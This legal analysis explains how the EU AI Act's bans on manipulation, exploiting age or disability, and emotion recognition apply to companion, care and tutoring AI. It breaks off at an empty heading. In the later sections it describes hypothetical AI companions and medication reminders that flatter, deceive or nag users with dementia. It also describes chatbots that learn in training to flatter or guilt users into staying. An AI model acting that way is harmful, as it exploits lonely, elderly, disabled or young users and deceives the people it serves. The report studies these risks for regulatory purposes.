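# How the EU AI Act's bans on exploiting age and disability apply to companion and care AI

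## What the AI Act bans, and which products are in question

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act regulates AI systems without forbidding them, but Article 5 bans practices that the EU considers incompatible with fundamental rights. Three of these bans matter for AI products that keep older people company, support disabled people, or talk to and teach children. They cover AI that manipulates people into significant harm, AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age or disability, and AI that infers emotions at work or in education.

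Such products have spread fast. In *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) describe AI companions as chatbots designed for personalised, emotionally engaging interaction, and observe that users can become strongly attached to them. They also point out that the EU has no law specific to these products, so they fall under general laws. Article 5 is the strictest provision that could apply, but it does not mention attachment. Whether its bans cover a company that designs a companion so that a lonely person will grow fond of it depends on conditions that the legislature wrote partly with other abuses in mind.

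### Tiers of risk, providers and deployers

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), referred to below as the Guidelines, describe how the AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers by risk. The top tier consists of the practices prohibited by Article 5. The second consists of high-risk systems, which companies may sell if the systems meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. The third carries only transparency duties under Article 50, such as making sure people know they are talking to a machine. The fourth covers all other systems, for which there are voluntary codes of conduct.

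An ordinary companion chatbot belongs to the transparency tier. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, has no entry for companionship, though it does include emotion recognition and several uses in education, such as evaluating learning outcomes. For many companion products, therefore, either Article 5 applies or the AI Act requires the maker to do little for the user beyond disclosing that the companion is an AI. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection and personal data, apply in both cases. The tiers can also overlap, since a high-risk system with all the required documentation may still engage in a prohibited practice.

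Most of the obligations fall on providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority in a professional capacity, as a care home or a school does. Providers outside the EU are covered if they offer the system there, even if it is free. Article 5 also applies to systems released under an open-source licence and to general-purpose chatbots that some people use as a friend. Each party is responsible for what it controls, so a school that used a system to read its pupils' emotions would break the ban even if the provider's terms of use prohibited this.

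### The conditions of the three bans

| Ban | What the system does | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a) | Deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | The aim or the effect is material distortion: the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to |
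| Vulnerability ban, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | The aim or the effect is material distortion of the person's behaviour. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to |
| Emotion recognition ban, Article 5(1)(f) | Infers people's emotions in a workplace or an education institution | Nothing further: neither distortion nor harm is necessary. Systems for medical or safety reasons are exempt |

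*Material distortion* means a substantial change in a person's behaviour that undermines their free choice. A product that doesn't meet every condition in a row is outside that ban, however objectionable it may be in other respects.

Under the manipulation ban, an authority has to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. Under the vulnerability ban, it has to show that the system exploits a weakness the person has because of age, disability or circumstances. The vulnerability ban requires no such technique, and its text does not mention informed decisions. It therefore better suits a companion that is open about being a machine but is built around its user's loneliness. Both bans depend on significant harm. The emotion recognition ban depends instead on where and why a system is used, which makes it easier to apply, but it does not protect a person who uses a mood-reading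 device alone at home.

The vulnerability ban was narrower when the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. That draft covered systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a specific group due to age or physical or mental disability "in order to" distort behaviour, and the resulting harm had to be physical or psychological. Under the 2024 law, a distorting effect is enough, even without that purpose. The law also protects individuals as well as groups, and adds people in a specific social or economic situation. Financial and economic harm now count, but harm of any kind has to be significant. Children's rights groups had wanted more. On 14 June 2023, as Parliament, Council and Commission opened their final negotiations, a coalition of more than 2000 organisations published its demands in Eurochild's *AI Act trilogues*. It asked negotiators to state explicitly that the ban protects children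 as a specific group, and to take children's needs into account in the threshold for the ban and the burden of proof. It also wanted the high-risk list to include any system intended to shape children's education or their cognitive and emotional development. The final Act met these demands only partly at best. Article 5 refers to age but does not name children, and it contains no separate threshold or rule of proof for them. Annex III covers certain educational uses but not systems that shape a child's emotional development.

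### The Guidelines and their legal weight

Words like "exploits" and "significant" are open to interpretation, and the AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply Article 5. The Commission published them on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. It had approved the text but not yet formally adopted it. According to heise online's *AI Act in practice*, adoption had to wait until the text was translated into all the official EU languages. All the language versions were available from 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and the adopted version bears the same date.

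The European Commission's Guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, and the Commission describes its examples as indicative because each case must be assessed on its facts. The Guidelines still matter, because the Commission wants national authorities to use them to apply the bans consistently across member states, and the Act requires member states to take them into account when setting penalties. A provider that departs from the Guidelines may be right about the law, but it would have to persuade a court.

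There is no sign that the Commission revised the guidelines in 2026. In June, its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), still offered only the 2025 text. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also treats the February 2025 text as current in its summer 2026 overview, *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, and warns that the text does not cover the bans added in 2026. The Commission is preparing a separate document for those bans. It is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, as Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reported.

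### What applies now

All three bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act but left the wording of these bans unchanged. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images or similar material of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

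Under the new bans, a provider whose system was never meant to produce such material is in breach only if that output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The manipulation and vulnerability bans contain no such test. The expectation that providers should build in safeguards against foreseeable harm under those two bans is based on the Guidelines, which is a weaker basis than a test in the Act itself and one that a provider could contest.

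The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply to stand-alone systems (those in Annex III) from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The bans have no such exemption, so even a companion launched before the AI Act existed has to comply with Article 5 today. The duty to tell users that they are interacting with an AI was not postponed either and has applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes. Until December 2027, the AI Act therefore governs companion and care AI mostly through its bans and transparency rules.

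### Four kinds of product

In this report, *companion AI* means a chatbot, voice assistant, toy or robot designed to maintain a continuing, personal relationship with its user. *Care AI* supports an older or disabled person in daily life, health or therapy, and many products fit both definitions.

ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a tabletop companion for older people who live alone. It has a screen and a lamp-like head that turns towards the user. It starts conversations unprompted, reminds the user to take medicine and suggests things to do. Its first market was the United States, but the AI Act would apply as soon as the company offered it in the EU. Relatives or care organisations often buy such devices for the user.

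Support and therapy chatbots work mostly through text. For example, Wysa leads people with anxiety or low mood through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on habits of thought. Not everyone who uses it is disabled, but for people with a lasting mental illness, a chatbot like this may be the help they use most. If the provider claims that the product treats or diagnoses a condition, EU medical device rules may also apply.

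Some companion products for children are toys. Gabbo, a soft toy from the American company Curio, uses a language model to hold spoken conversations with young children. Children also use companion chatbots that were not made specifically for them. One is Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters and, with Replika, is one of the two platforms that Negreiro and Anaç name. In November 2025 the company closed its open-ended chats to users under 18. Whether a product is made for children could matter under the vulnerability ban, because the maker of a talking toy knows that its users are small children, while the provider of a general chatbot may argue that it did not seek child users or know it had them.

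AI tutors are less obviously companions. Khanmigo, which the American non-profit Khan Academy launched in 2023, is designed to guide pupils to an answer with questions instead of giving it to them. But a tutor that talks to the same child every day, remembers what she finds hard and encourages her may come to resemble a companion. A school that adopts such a tutor becomes a deployer, and the ban on emotion recognition also becomes relevant.

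### Products that people use at home

Much of this use takes place in private. Article 2(10) of the AI Act exempts people who use an AI system in a purely personal, non-professional activity from the obligations of deployers. If a daughter buys a talking robot for her father, neither of them has duties under the Act.

The European Commission defines this exclusion fairly narrowly in paragraphs 34 and 35 of the Guidelines. An activity that regularly earns money is professional, so a self-employed carer who uses a companion app with her clients is a deployer. The exclusion also does not cover people acting on behalf of a professional deployer, or criminal activity, even if the offender gains nothing. It would not cover a nephew who used a voice companion to defraud his aunt.

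More importantly for the products above, the exclusion helps only the user. The AI Act still applies to the system, and its provider, importer and distributor keep their obligations. The Commission's example is an emotion recognition system that an autistic person uses privately. That person has no obligations as a deployer, but the system remains high-risk and its provider has to comply in full. Likewise, if the father's robot exploited his age in a way that met all the conditions of the vulnerability ban, the provider would be liable even if only his family had ever used it. A care home would be a second responsible party, and its staff might notice that something was wrong. At home there is usually only the provider, so any protection the AI Act gives has to be built into the product before it arrives.

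The 2026 amendment has made this less clear for some robots. It moved the EU's Machinery Regulation into Section B of Annex I, and Article 2(2) now lists the only provisions of the AI Act that apply to high-risk AI systems related to products in that section. The list does not include Article 5. On a literal reading, a care robot would be exempt from the bans if it counts as machinery and its AI is high-risk because it performs a safety function. The legislature is unlikely to have meant this. The European Parliament and Council explain the move in the recitals by the overlap between two sets of safety requirements, and the rules that the Commission must write to fill the gap concern high-risk requirements, not manipulation or exploitation. Lewis Silkin describes the change as an exclusion from the Act's high-risk rules. The literal reading would also exempt a robot strong enough to lift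 a patient from the ban on exploiting the patient's dementia, but not a tabletop robot. Few companions should be affected in any case. Under the amended Act, AI that serves only user assistance or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety, so a robot that only chats would not become high-risk on this ground, and Article 5 would apply to it as usual.

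## Who counts as vulnerable because of age or disability

Galli and Novelli (2024), in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, counted 19 uses of the word "vulnerability" in the Act but found no definition. The Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers "any" vulnerability of a person or a specific group, but only if it is "due to" age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

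In paragraph 102 of the Guidelines, the European Commission reads the first part of this broadly. A vulnerability can be cognitive, emotional, physical or of some other kind, as long as it can affect a person's ability to make informed decisions or otherwise influence their behaviour. Emotional susceptibility therefore counts, which matters for products that affect users' feelings. The Commission reads the second part strictly. The susceptibility must result from belonging to one of the listed groups, whose members "in principle" have less capacity to recognise or resist manipulation and exploitation. This ban does not cover people who are vulnerable for any other reason.

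It is hard to argue that the ban was meant to cover every human weakness, because the final text mentions neither credulity nor personality, although the legislature had wider lists to choose from. As Galli and Novelli point out, the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices also recognises credulity as something that makes consumers vulnerable. A 2023 version of the ban, quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), included "known or predicted personality traits", which could have covered a companion that identified a user as anxious or clinging and exploited that trait.

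### What "due to" requires

The text better supports reading "due to" to mean that age must have caused the weakness. The other possible reading is that belonging to the group is enough, so any weakness of an old person counts. If a man of 70 has fallen for flattery all his life, a chatbot that flatters him into spending his savings exploits a weakness he already had at 30. The Commission also describes a cause when it writes that the susceptibility must be "the result of" belonging to the group.

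The ban can't require an authority to have medical proof about each user, because it applies from the moment a provider puts a system on the market, when there may be no users yet, and it protects groups as well as individuals. A workable test is whether the product makes use of a susceptibility that people commonly have because of their age or disability. For a complaint about one user, the authority would also look at that person's circumstances.

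Children's vulnerability is easy to link to their age. Article 5 gives no age limit, but the European Commission counts everyone under 18 as a child, following the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The Commission says that children as a group are limited by their stage of development in judging what is real and what intentions lie behind an AI-driven interaction, and that they are particularly prone to forming attachments to AI agents. A child's tendency to form attachments is therefore a vulnerability due to age, and nobody has to show that the child was lonely or troubled.

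The age limit of 18 is the same for a four-year-old and a 17-year-old, though they understand chatbots very differently. Because Article 5 refers to "age" rather than "childhood", a 19-year-old could still argue that her youth made her susceptible, but she would have to show it without the general presumption that helps a 17-year-old.

For older people there is no minimum age and no such presumption, so being 82 does not by itself make someone vulnerable. The Commission writes that older people "might" have reduced cognitive capacities, even without dementia, and might struggle with the complexity of modern AI. It considers them vulnerable "in those cases".

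The definition of disability comes from Directive (EU) 2019/882, which sets accessibility requirements for products and services. It covers people with a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, combined with the barriers they meet, may keep them from taking part in society fully and as equals. Deafness, dementia and long-term depression can qualify. A few weeks of low mood after losing a job would not, because the impairment has to be long-term. The definition doesn't mention a diagnosis or certificate, so a person who has never sought one may still be covered. In the Guidelines, the Commission writes "hinder" where the directive has "may hinder". The directive's wording should prevail, since Recital 29 of the AI Act refers to the directive. Under that wording, nobody has to prove that exclusion has already happened.

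### Why the exclusion of loneliness matters

In paragraph 109 of the Guidelines, the European Commission writes that situations anyone may experience, such as loneliness, do not count as a specific social or economic situation. This excludes a reason many people turn to AI companions, and one that a company wanting to exploit its users would probably target first. The Commission takes "specific" to mean a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group. Recital 29 gives the examples of people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities, and the Commission adds that temporary circumstances such as unemployment, heavy debt or migration status may count too.

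The exploitation of loneliness may still come under the manipulation ban, as the Commission notes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also points to this ban, Article 5(1)(a), for exploitation that does not relate to one of the listed groups. Relying on it puts users at a disadvantage, because a breach of the manipulation ban is harder to prove. According to *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), published by the European consumer organisation BEUC with a law clinic at Sciences Po, the ban has limited reach over companions, partly because it is uncertain which practices count as manipulative or deceptive.

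The Commission excludes loneliness only in its passage on social and economic situations, on the ground that loneliness is not specific "from a socio-economic perspective". It does not say that loneliness brought on by old age or disability falls outside the ban. *The AI Act explained* (2025), by the Dutch law firm Holla, also places loneliness "generally" outside the ban under the socio-economic heading. Loneliness is therefore not itself a ground of protection, but depending on the person, it can be an emotional vulnerability produced by one of the grounds.

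### Three lonely users

Suppose three people live alone and talk every evening to the same AI companion, which its maker built to profit from their loneliness. If the ban's other conditions are met, the remaining question is whether each person's loneliness is due to age or disability.

The first user is 45. He moved to a new city for work and knows nobody there. The vulnerability ban does not protect him, because his age did not cause his loneliness, he has no disability, and having no friends in a new city is the sort of situation that paragraph 109 excludes. The ban could protect him if he had a lasting depression that made him withdraw from people, or if he had arrived as a refugee and his uncertain status kept him isolated. Otherwise, he has only the manipulation ban and laws outside the AI Act. Adults like him do come to harm. Figueroa (2026) recounts that a group of women suffered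 psychological distress when a "boyfriend app" shut down, and that one man spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend. Neither account mentions age or disability.

The second user is 82 and has had no cognitive decline. A provider would argue that she can recognise and resist exploitation as well as a woman of 50 can, and that a widow of 45 may be just as lonely. The Guidelines give this argument some support, because they attribute older people's vulnerability to reduced cognition and difficulty with technology.

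However, the European Commission includes emotional susceptibility in its definition of vulnerability and speaks of "cognitive and other limitations" in older people. One of its two examples is a robot that exploits older people's "vulnerable situation", with no mention of cognitive decline. If this woman is lonely because her husband and most of her friends have died and she can no longer drive, her loneliness has causes that ordinarily come with living to 82, whereas bereavement at 45 has little to do with age. But if she has kept to herself since her twenties, her age doesn't explain her loneliness, and she is in the same position as the man of 45.

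The better view is that the ban can protect her where evidence ties her loneliness to her age. That evidence may include the product itself, since a company that designs and advertises a companion for older people who live alone has linked age to loneliness and would find it hard to deny the link later. Her case against the maker of a general chatbot would be weaker because that maker has made no such link. If hearing loss keeps her from company, she may also be able to rely on disability instead, because she has a long-term sensory impairment. No court has decided whether loneliness tied to age is enough, and a cautious authority could conclude from the Guidelines that it is not.

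The third user, who is also 82 and has early dementia, is the clearest case. Dementia is a long-term impairment and therefore a disability, so it still counts if a provider objects that it is a disease and not a consequence of age, as it might, since some people develop dementia in their fifties. The Commission accepts that vulnerabilities can accumulate and considers that a combination may make the harm worse.

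Even here, an authority should name the susceptibility that the product exploits. Dementia may make her forget that the voice belongs to a machine, or that she has already paid for the month. A companion that relied on either would exploit her impairment directly. If it exploited only her loneliness, the authority would have to show that dementia or age had contributed to that loneliness, and it often could. Being vulnerable in this sense does not mean that she lacks the legal capacity to decide whether to have an AI companion.

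### Vulnerability without fixed groups

The line between the man of 45 and the two women of 82 is uncomfortable because the same product may affect all three in the same way. Under several theories of vulnerability, the line would fall elsewhere or disappear.

The American legal theorist Martha Fineman regards vulnerability as universal. As Galli and Novelli summarize her work, people are vulnerable because they have bodies, and they can reduce the possibility of injury and misfortune but never remove it. How exposed each person is depends on social and political conditions. Applying this view to Article 5 would remove the list of groups, and all three users would qualify.

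Treating everyone as vulnerable would be simple, but it would undermine a feature of the vulnerability ban that helps the groups it now covers. Under this ban, unlike the manipulation ban, an authority need not show that the system impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission justifies the difference by the reduced capacity of children and other vulnerable people to make such decisions and protect themselves. That justification would no longer hold if the ban covered everyone. The legislature would have to either restore the requirement, which would weaken protection for children and people with dementia, or accept a ban that could reach any product that harms people by exploiting an ordinary human weakness.

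The bioethicist Florencia Luna thinks of vulnerability as layers rather than labels. Galli and Novelli explain that a layer may come from a lack of knowledge, a violation of rights, a temporary situation or the person's own characteristics, and that several layers can overlap. Someone using this approach to assess the clear-minded woman of 82 would ask about her bereavement, her hearing, her experience with chatbots and whether anyone visits her, rather than whether she belongs to a vulnerable group. She might be less exposed than the man of 45.

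EU law already reflects Luna's approach to a small extent, since vulnerabilities can accumulate under the ban. But only layers with a listed cause count, and Galli and Novelli criticise the Act for providing no criteria to assess how they combine. A child in poverty and a well-educated child from a rich family both count simply as children. Luna's approach would describe people more accurately, but it would be harder for providers to apply. A provider can know that a toy is for five-year-olds, but it cannot know in advance which layers of vulnerability apply to thousands of strangers.

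Other writers trace vulnerability to the person's relationship with the system. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on the ethics of human-like AI, calls vulnerability "pathogenic" when an intervention meant to reduce harm creates or worsens it. This would happen, for example, if a family bought an old man an AI companion to relieve his loneliness and he stopped seeing his neighbours because of it.

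Galli and Novelli argue that people are vulnerable in every interaction with an AI system. How vulnerable they are depends on the system's purpose, context of use, autonomy, way of communicating and appearance. A talking robot with a face, used in someone's bedroom, would therefore make them more vulnerable than a text box used in an office. Galli and Novelli found one provision of the AI Act, Article 7(2)(h), that treats vulnerability as a matter of unequal power, but it only guides the Commission in amending the list of high-risk systems and does not directly protect users.

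Galli and Novelli propose to close the gap without changing the law, by arguing that a conversation with an AI companion could count as a "specific social situation" under Article 5(1)(b). Sociologists and psychologists describe a social situation by features such as the participants' goals, roles and rules, and such a conversation has all of these. This reading would bring the man of 45 within the ban. The Act's wording gives it some support, because it says "social *or* economic" where the Commission often writes "socio-economic". But a court is unlikely to adopt it. Paragraph 109 of the Guidelines, which came out after Galli and Novelli wrote, strongly supports the opposite reading, and the word "specific" would add little if every user of every companion were in such a situation.

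### Vulnerabilities that emerge during use

Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) challenge the use of fixed groups more directly in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*. They observe that the law protects vulnerable people by group (as in discrimination law), by capacity (as with children) or by context (as in consumer sales). In each case, legislators have to know of the vulnerability beforehand. They argue that with companion AI, a vulnerability can emerge from the relationship itself, in a person who had no obvious weakness at the start.

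They describe several ways this might happen. A chatbot that behaves as though it has needs may lead a user to look after it at the expense of their own wellbeing. Private conversation with a chatbot that nearly always agrees can become an echo chamber for the user. The user pays for a kind of relationship that is normally free, and the company can alter or end it at any time. Some users have been disoriented and distressed when a company did so.

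In January, the 45-year-old man from the earlier example finds the companion pleasant and could easily stop using it. By June he has turned down invitations in order to talk to it and has moved to a more expensive subscription. He is far more exposed than he was, but the vulnerability ban still doesn't cover him, because neither age nor disability explains the change. If emergent vulnerability counted, the ban would protect him by June, and the provider would have to watch for signs of dependence for as long as he used the product.

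It is unclear how common this pattern is. Teo and colleagues offer a concept backed by individual cases and earlier studies, and they call for research that follows users over time. They accept that most documented interactions with companions are harmless. They also see a problem with using a prohibition here, because a rule that applies from the outset cannot depend on how each user experiences the product. A provider would also have to monitor intimate conversations closely to notice that someone was becoming dependent, which creates a privacy problem.

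For people in the listed groups, the current text can address much of what worries Teo and colleagues. The ban covers the use of a system as well as its sale, and it can apply when a system distorts behaviour even if that was not the objective. If a child's attachment grows over six months because the child is young, the vulnerability is due to age no matter when it became serious. Teo and colleagues are therefore most persuasive about adults whom no listed ground covers. They also warn that a fixed age limit may leave nobody accountable for harm to people just above it.

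The list of grounds for vulnerability is unlikely to grow soon. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most of the member states consulted saw no need to amend the list of prohibited practices because they lacked practical experience with the bans. The consultation meeting took place in May 2025, three months after the bans began to apply. The only addition a member state suggested concerned malware.

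### Whether the ban treats disability and age as weaknesses

Disability-rights advocates instead criticise how the Act treats the people it does list. Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, object that the Act mentions disability in only six places and frames it narrowly as a vulnerability, although one in four adults in Europe has a disability. They favour the social model, which holds that design and surroundings disable people, as stairs disable a wheelchair user. They also criticise the Act for leaving accessibility to voluntary codes. That goes too far, since Article 16 requires providers of high-risk systems to meet EU accessibility rules, but the criticism is fair for most companion AI.

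The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, to which the EU is a party, similarly describes disability as the result of impairments interacting with barriers, and Directive 2019/882 uses almost the same words. The AI Act therefore adopts a definition that the critics can largely accept. The problem is that the European Commission repeats this definition in its Guidelines but also writes of "limitations and weaknesses in persons with disabilities", and says that they are easier to influence "due to their impairment", without mentioning barriers.

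This affects who gets protection. Consider a deaf man who is lonely because hardly anyone in his town knows sign language and local clubs provide no interpreter. He reads and reasons well, and deafness does not make him gullible. The ban covers a companion that exploits his isolation only if vulnerability can come from the impairment together with these barriers, as the definition implies, rather than from the impairment alone. The social model would extend the ban to some of the loneliness that companions exploit. It would also make one of the Commission's exclusions harder to apply. According to the Guidelines, an app that disabled people cannot use is inaccessible but does not exploit them. But a barrier makes a blind user vulnerable if she can start a subscription by voice and cannot find the button to cancel it. A provider that knows this and keeps charging her is doing more than neglecting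 accessibility.

The best reply to the objection is that the ban restricts companies and takes nothing away from disabled people, who can still use companion AI. Article 16 of the Convention also requires states to protect disabled people from exploitation, and a law can hardly give a group extra protection without naming it. This reply supports having a disability ground, but not the Commission's wording, which could describe the same protection without locating the weakness in the person. A provider that takes this wording to mean that disabled people are gullible may shut disabled adults out of ordinary features to be safe.

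The Commission discusses older people alongside children, but it presumes only children to be vulnerable. It says that older people "might" have reduced cognition, even without dementia, and treats them as vulnerable in the cases where they do. This is one reply to the objection that most people of 82 do not have dementia and that many would resent being compared with a ten-year-old. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the Guidelines cite on this point, recognises older people's right to a life of dignity and independence, and respect for their independence would require that they not be presumed vulnerable.

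However, this reply puts the clear-minded woman of 82 at a disadvantage. Without a presumption, she has to show that her susceptibility is connected to her age, and the Guidelines make that easiest for people in cognitive decline. An authority could instead consider how old age has changed her circumstances, such as through the deaths of friends or the loss of a driving licence. That would protect her without suggesting that she can't think for herself.

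## Exploitation, manipulation and lawful persuasion

A user's age or disability does not trigger the vulnerability ban unless the system exploits it. A device that speaks slowly because its user has dementia does not exploit the dementia. The manipulation ban protects everyone, but only against certain techniques. Neither ban covers ordinary persuasion. This matters for care AI because a medication reminder is of little use if it can never persuade a reluctant patient.

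### Four versions of a medication reminder

Suppose a man of 80 with early dementia uses a talking medication reminder. The company that makes it also sells expensive vitamin supplements, and he would lose much of his savings if he kept buying them.

The device persuades him lawfully if it simply tells him that it is nine o'clock, that his doctor prescribed the tablet for his blood pressure, and that skipping it raises his risk of a stroke. In paragraphs 127 to 131 of the Guidelines, the European Commission says that persuasion is open about its aims, is accurate, and helps a person weigh the information and choose freely. It may also appeal to emotions, so the device could mention the granddaughter whose wedding he wants to attend. The Commission expects persuasion to benefit both sides, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator and harms the other person. Free consent and compliance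 with other laws, such as data protection law, count in a provider's favour but do not by themselves make a practice lawful.

Now suppose the device's software has detected from months of conversation that he agrees to almost anything after praise, especially when he is tired. At ten in the evening, the device praises him and then offers the supplements. Praise is harmless in itself, but here it is part of a purposefully manipulative technique. The Commission uses this term for techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence or control behaviour in a way that undermines free choice. They typically target cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or the situation a person is in. They need not be hidden, because the ban also protects people who notice an attempt to influence them but cannot resist it.

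The device could also falsely tell him that his doctor has added the supplements to his prescription. That is a deceptive technique, which in paragraph 70 means presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in ways that undermine their free choice. A true statement can also be deceptive. The Court of Justice has held in consumer law that accurate information may mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. For example, "Your doctor knows about these supplements" would be accurate but misleading if the doctor had advised against them.

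Finally, the device might ask him every twenty minutes, openly and truthfully, whether he would like to order. Most people find the tenth request easier to refuse than the first, but this man has forgotten the other nine and eventually agrees. The device arguably uses no manipulative technique, but it exploits his dementia. In paragraph 103, the European Commission defines exploitation as "objectively making use" of a vulnerability in a way that harms the person or someone else. If the same persistence got him to take his prescribed tablet, it would rely on the same weakness but would not be exploitation, because it would not harm him.

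A technical fault is harder to classify. Suppose the device repeats its reminder until he presses a button, and he forgets to press it and takes a second dose. His dementia makes the fault dangerous, but the device does not make use of it. The Commission takes a similar view of a system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data. However, it adds in paragraph 110 that a provider does exploit such people if it knows of the unlawful discrimination and the serious harm likely to follow, and fails to correct the system. By analogy, a company that kept selling the reminder after learning about the double doses could be exploiting its users' dementia, although the analogy is imperfect because paragraph 110 concerns discrimination.

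### Material distortion and informed decisions

Both bans apply only if the technique or act of exploitation has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. If flattery only makes the man listen to an offer that he then declines, the effect is too slight. Authorities can act before a distortion has happened if there are sufficient signs that the system is capable of causing it. They can rely on scientific knowledge and information about how the system affects people in real life.

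Under the manipulation ban, the technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so change what they decide. According to paragraph 79, an informed decision requires people to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. Few users of any chatbot understand that last point, so ignorance of it can't be enough to show a breach. An authority has to show that the technique itself made the person's decision substantially less informed or less free.

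The vulnerability ban contains no such requirement. The European Commission's justification is that vulnerable people are already less able to make such decisions. An impairment test would also be hard to apply to them, because it compares what a person could decide with and without the technique. A five-year-old cannot judge whether a subscription is worth its price even before her talking toy mentions it, so it would be hard to prove that the toy had made her judgement worse. The manipulation ban alone would therefore give the least protection to people who understood the least to begin with.

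The vulnerability ban also does not mention a decision that the person "would not have otherwise taken". This makes it better suited to gradual changes in which no single decision stands out, such as a child's habit of staying up with a toy. The Guidelines are not entirely consistent on this point. Paragraph 77 includes the impairment of informed decisions in the meaning of material distortion, but under paragraph 113 the concept has the same meaning in both bans except for that impairment. The sensible reading is that the vulnerability ban still requires a substantial change in behaviour causally linked to the exploitation, but does not require proof of what the person would have understood or decided without the system.

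### Choosing between the two bans

The reminder that flatters a man with dementia could fall under both bans. Paragraphs 122 to 125 of the Guidelines tell authorities to look at the dominant aspect of the exploitation. If the exploitation would work regardless of people's particular vulnerabilities, the manipulation ban takes precedence, though the authority should still consider how the technique affects vulnerable people. If the system targets a group that is vulnerable because of age, disability or circumstances, or aims to exploit their vulnerabilities, the vulnerability ban applies. For example, the European Commission places rapid image flashes that influence purchases under the manipulation ban, and insurance offers that exploit older people's reduced cognitive capacity under the vulnerability ban.

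On this approach, nagging that works because the man forgets his earlier refusals falls under the vulnerability ban, while a lie about his prescription that would fool almost anyone falls under the manipulation ban. Flattery is less clear because it works on most people, but perhaps much better on him.

Which ban applies matters because under the manipulation ban the authority also has to prove the impaired decision. A provider of a general chatbot could therefore argue that its methods work on everyone and so fall under the manipulation ban, even when the person harmed is a child. That result would be perverse, because the company would benefit from having manipulated more people. Article 5 contains no rule on which ban takes precedence, and the Guidelines are not binding. An authority could reasonably examine the conduct under both bans and rely on whichever breach it can prove, as long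 as it does not punish the same conduct twice.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

Both bans apply if material distortion of behaviour is either the objective or the effect. The objective can be the provider's, the deployer's or the system's own, because the AI Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that pursue implicit objectives. This objective is different from the "intended purpose" stated in the provider's manuals and advertising, which would rarely mention manipulation.

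This matters for chatbots because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rate highly. If people rate flattering answers higher, the model learns to flatter. A company may also reward a model for keeping users in conversation. If users stay longer after a remark that makes them feel guilty about leaving, training will make such remarks more frequent, although nobody at the company wrote or wanted them. A medication reminder trained to maximise the number of confirmed doses could likewise start exaggerating the danger of missing one.

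The European Commission accepts in paragraphs 69 and 73 that a system may learn to manipulate or deceive during training, and that the manipulation ban can apply even if no human intended this. One of its examples is a well-being chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits that leads some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The provider would breach the ban if it could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, and took no appropriate precautions.

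Under paragraph 69, a system whose manipulation is "merely incidental" does not deploy purposefully manipulative techniques, as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures to prevent and mitigate any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission does not define "incidental". A single odd remark would presumably qualify, but a pattern that recurs across many conversations because training rewarded it should not, especially if the provider profits from it and could have found it in its own data.

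The Commission makes a similar allowance for hallucinations, which are false statements that a chatbot generates by mistake. They might not count as deceptive techniques if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in appropriate safeguards. But this allowance assumes that the system is neither intended for nor used in sensitive contexts where serious consequences are likely. The Commission's examples include health and education, so the makers of medication reminders and AI tutors will find the allowance harder to rely on than the maker of a travel assistant.

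The exception for incidental behaviour also seems to apply only to the manipulation ban, because it is based on an interpretation of the word "purposefully", which does not appear in the vulnerability ban. A toymaker accused of exploiting children could not simply reply that the behaviour was incidental. It could still argue that the harm was not reasonably foreseeable or that it took proper precautions, since the Commission considers both points under both bans.

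### What providers of general-purpose chatbots must do

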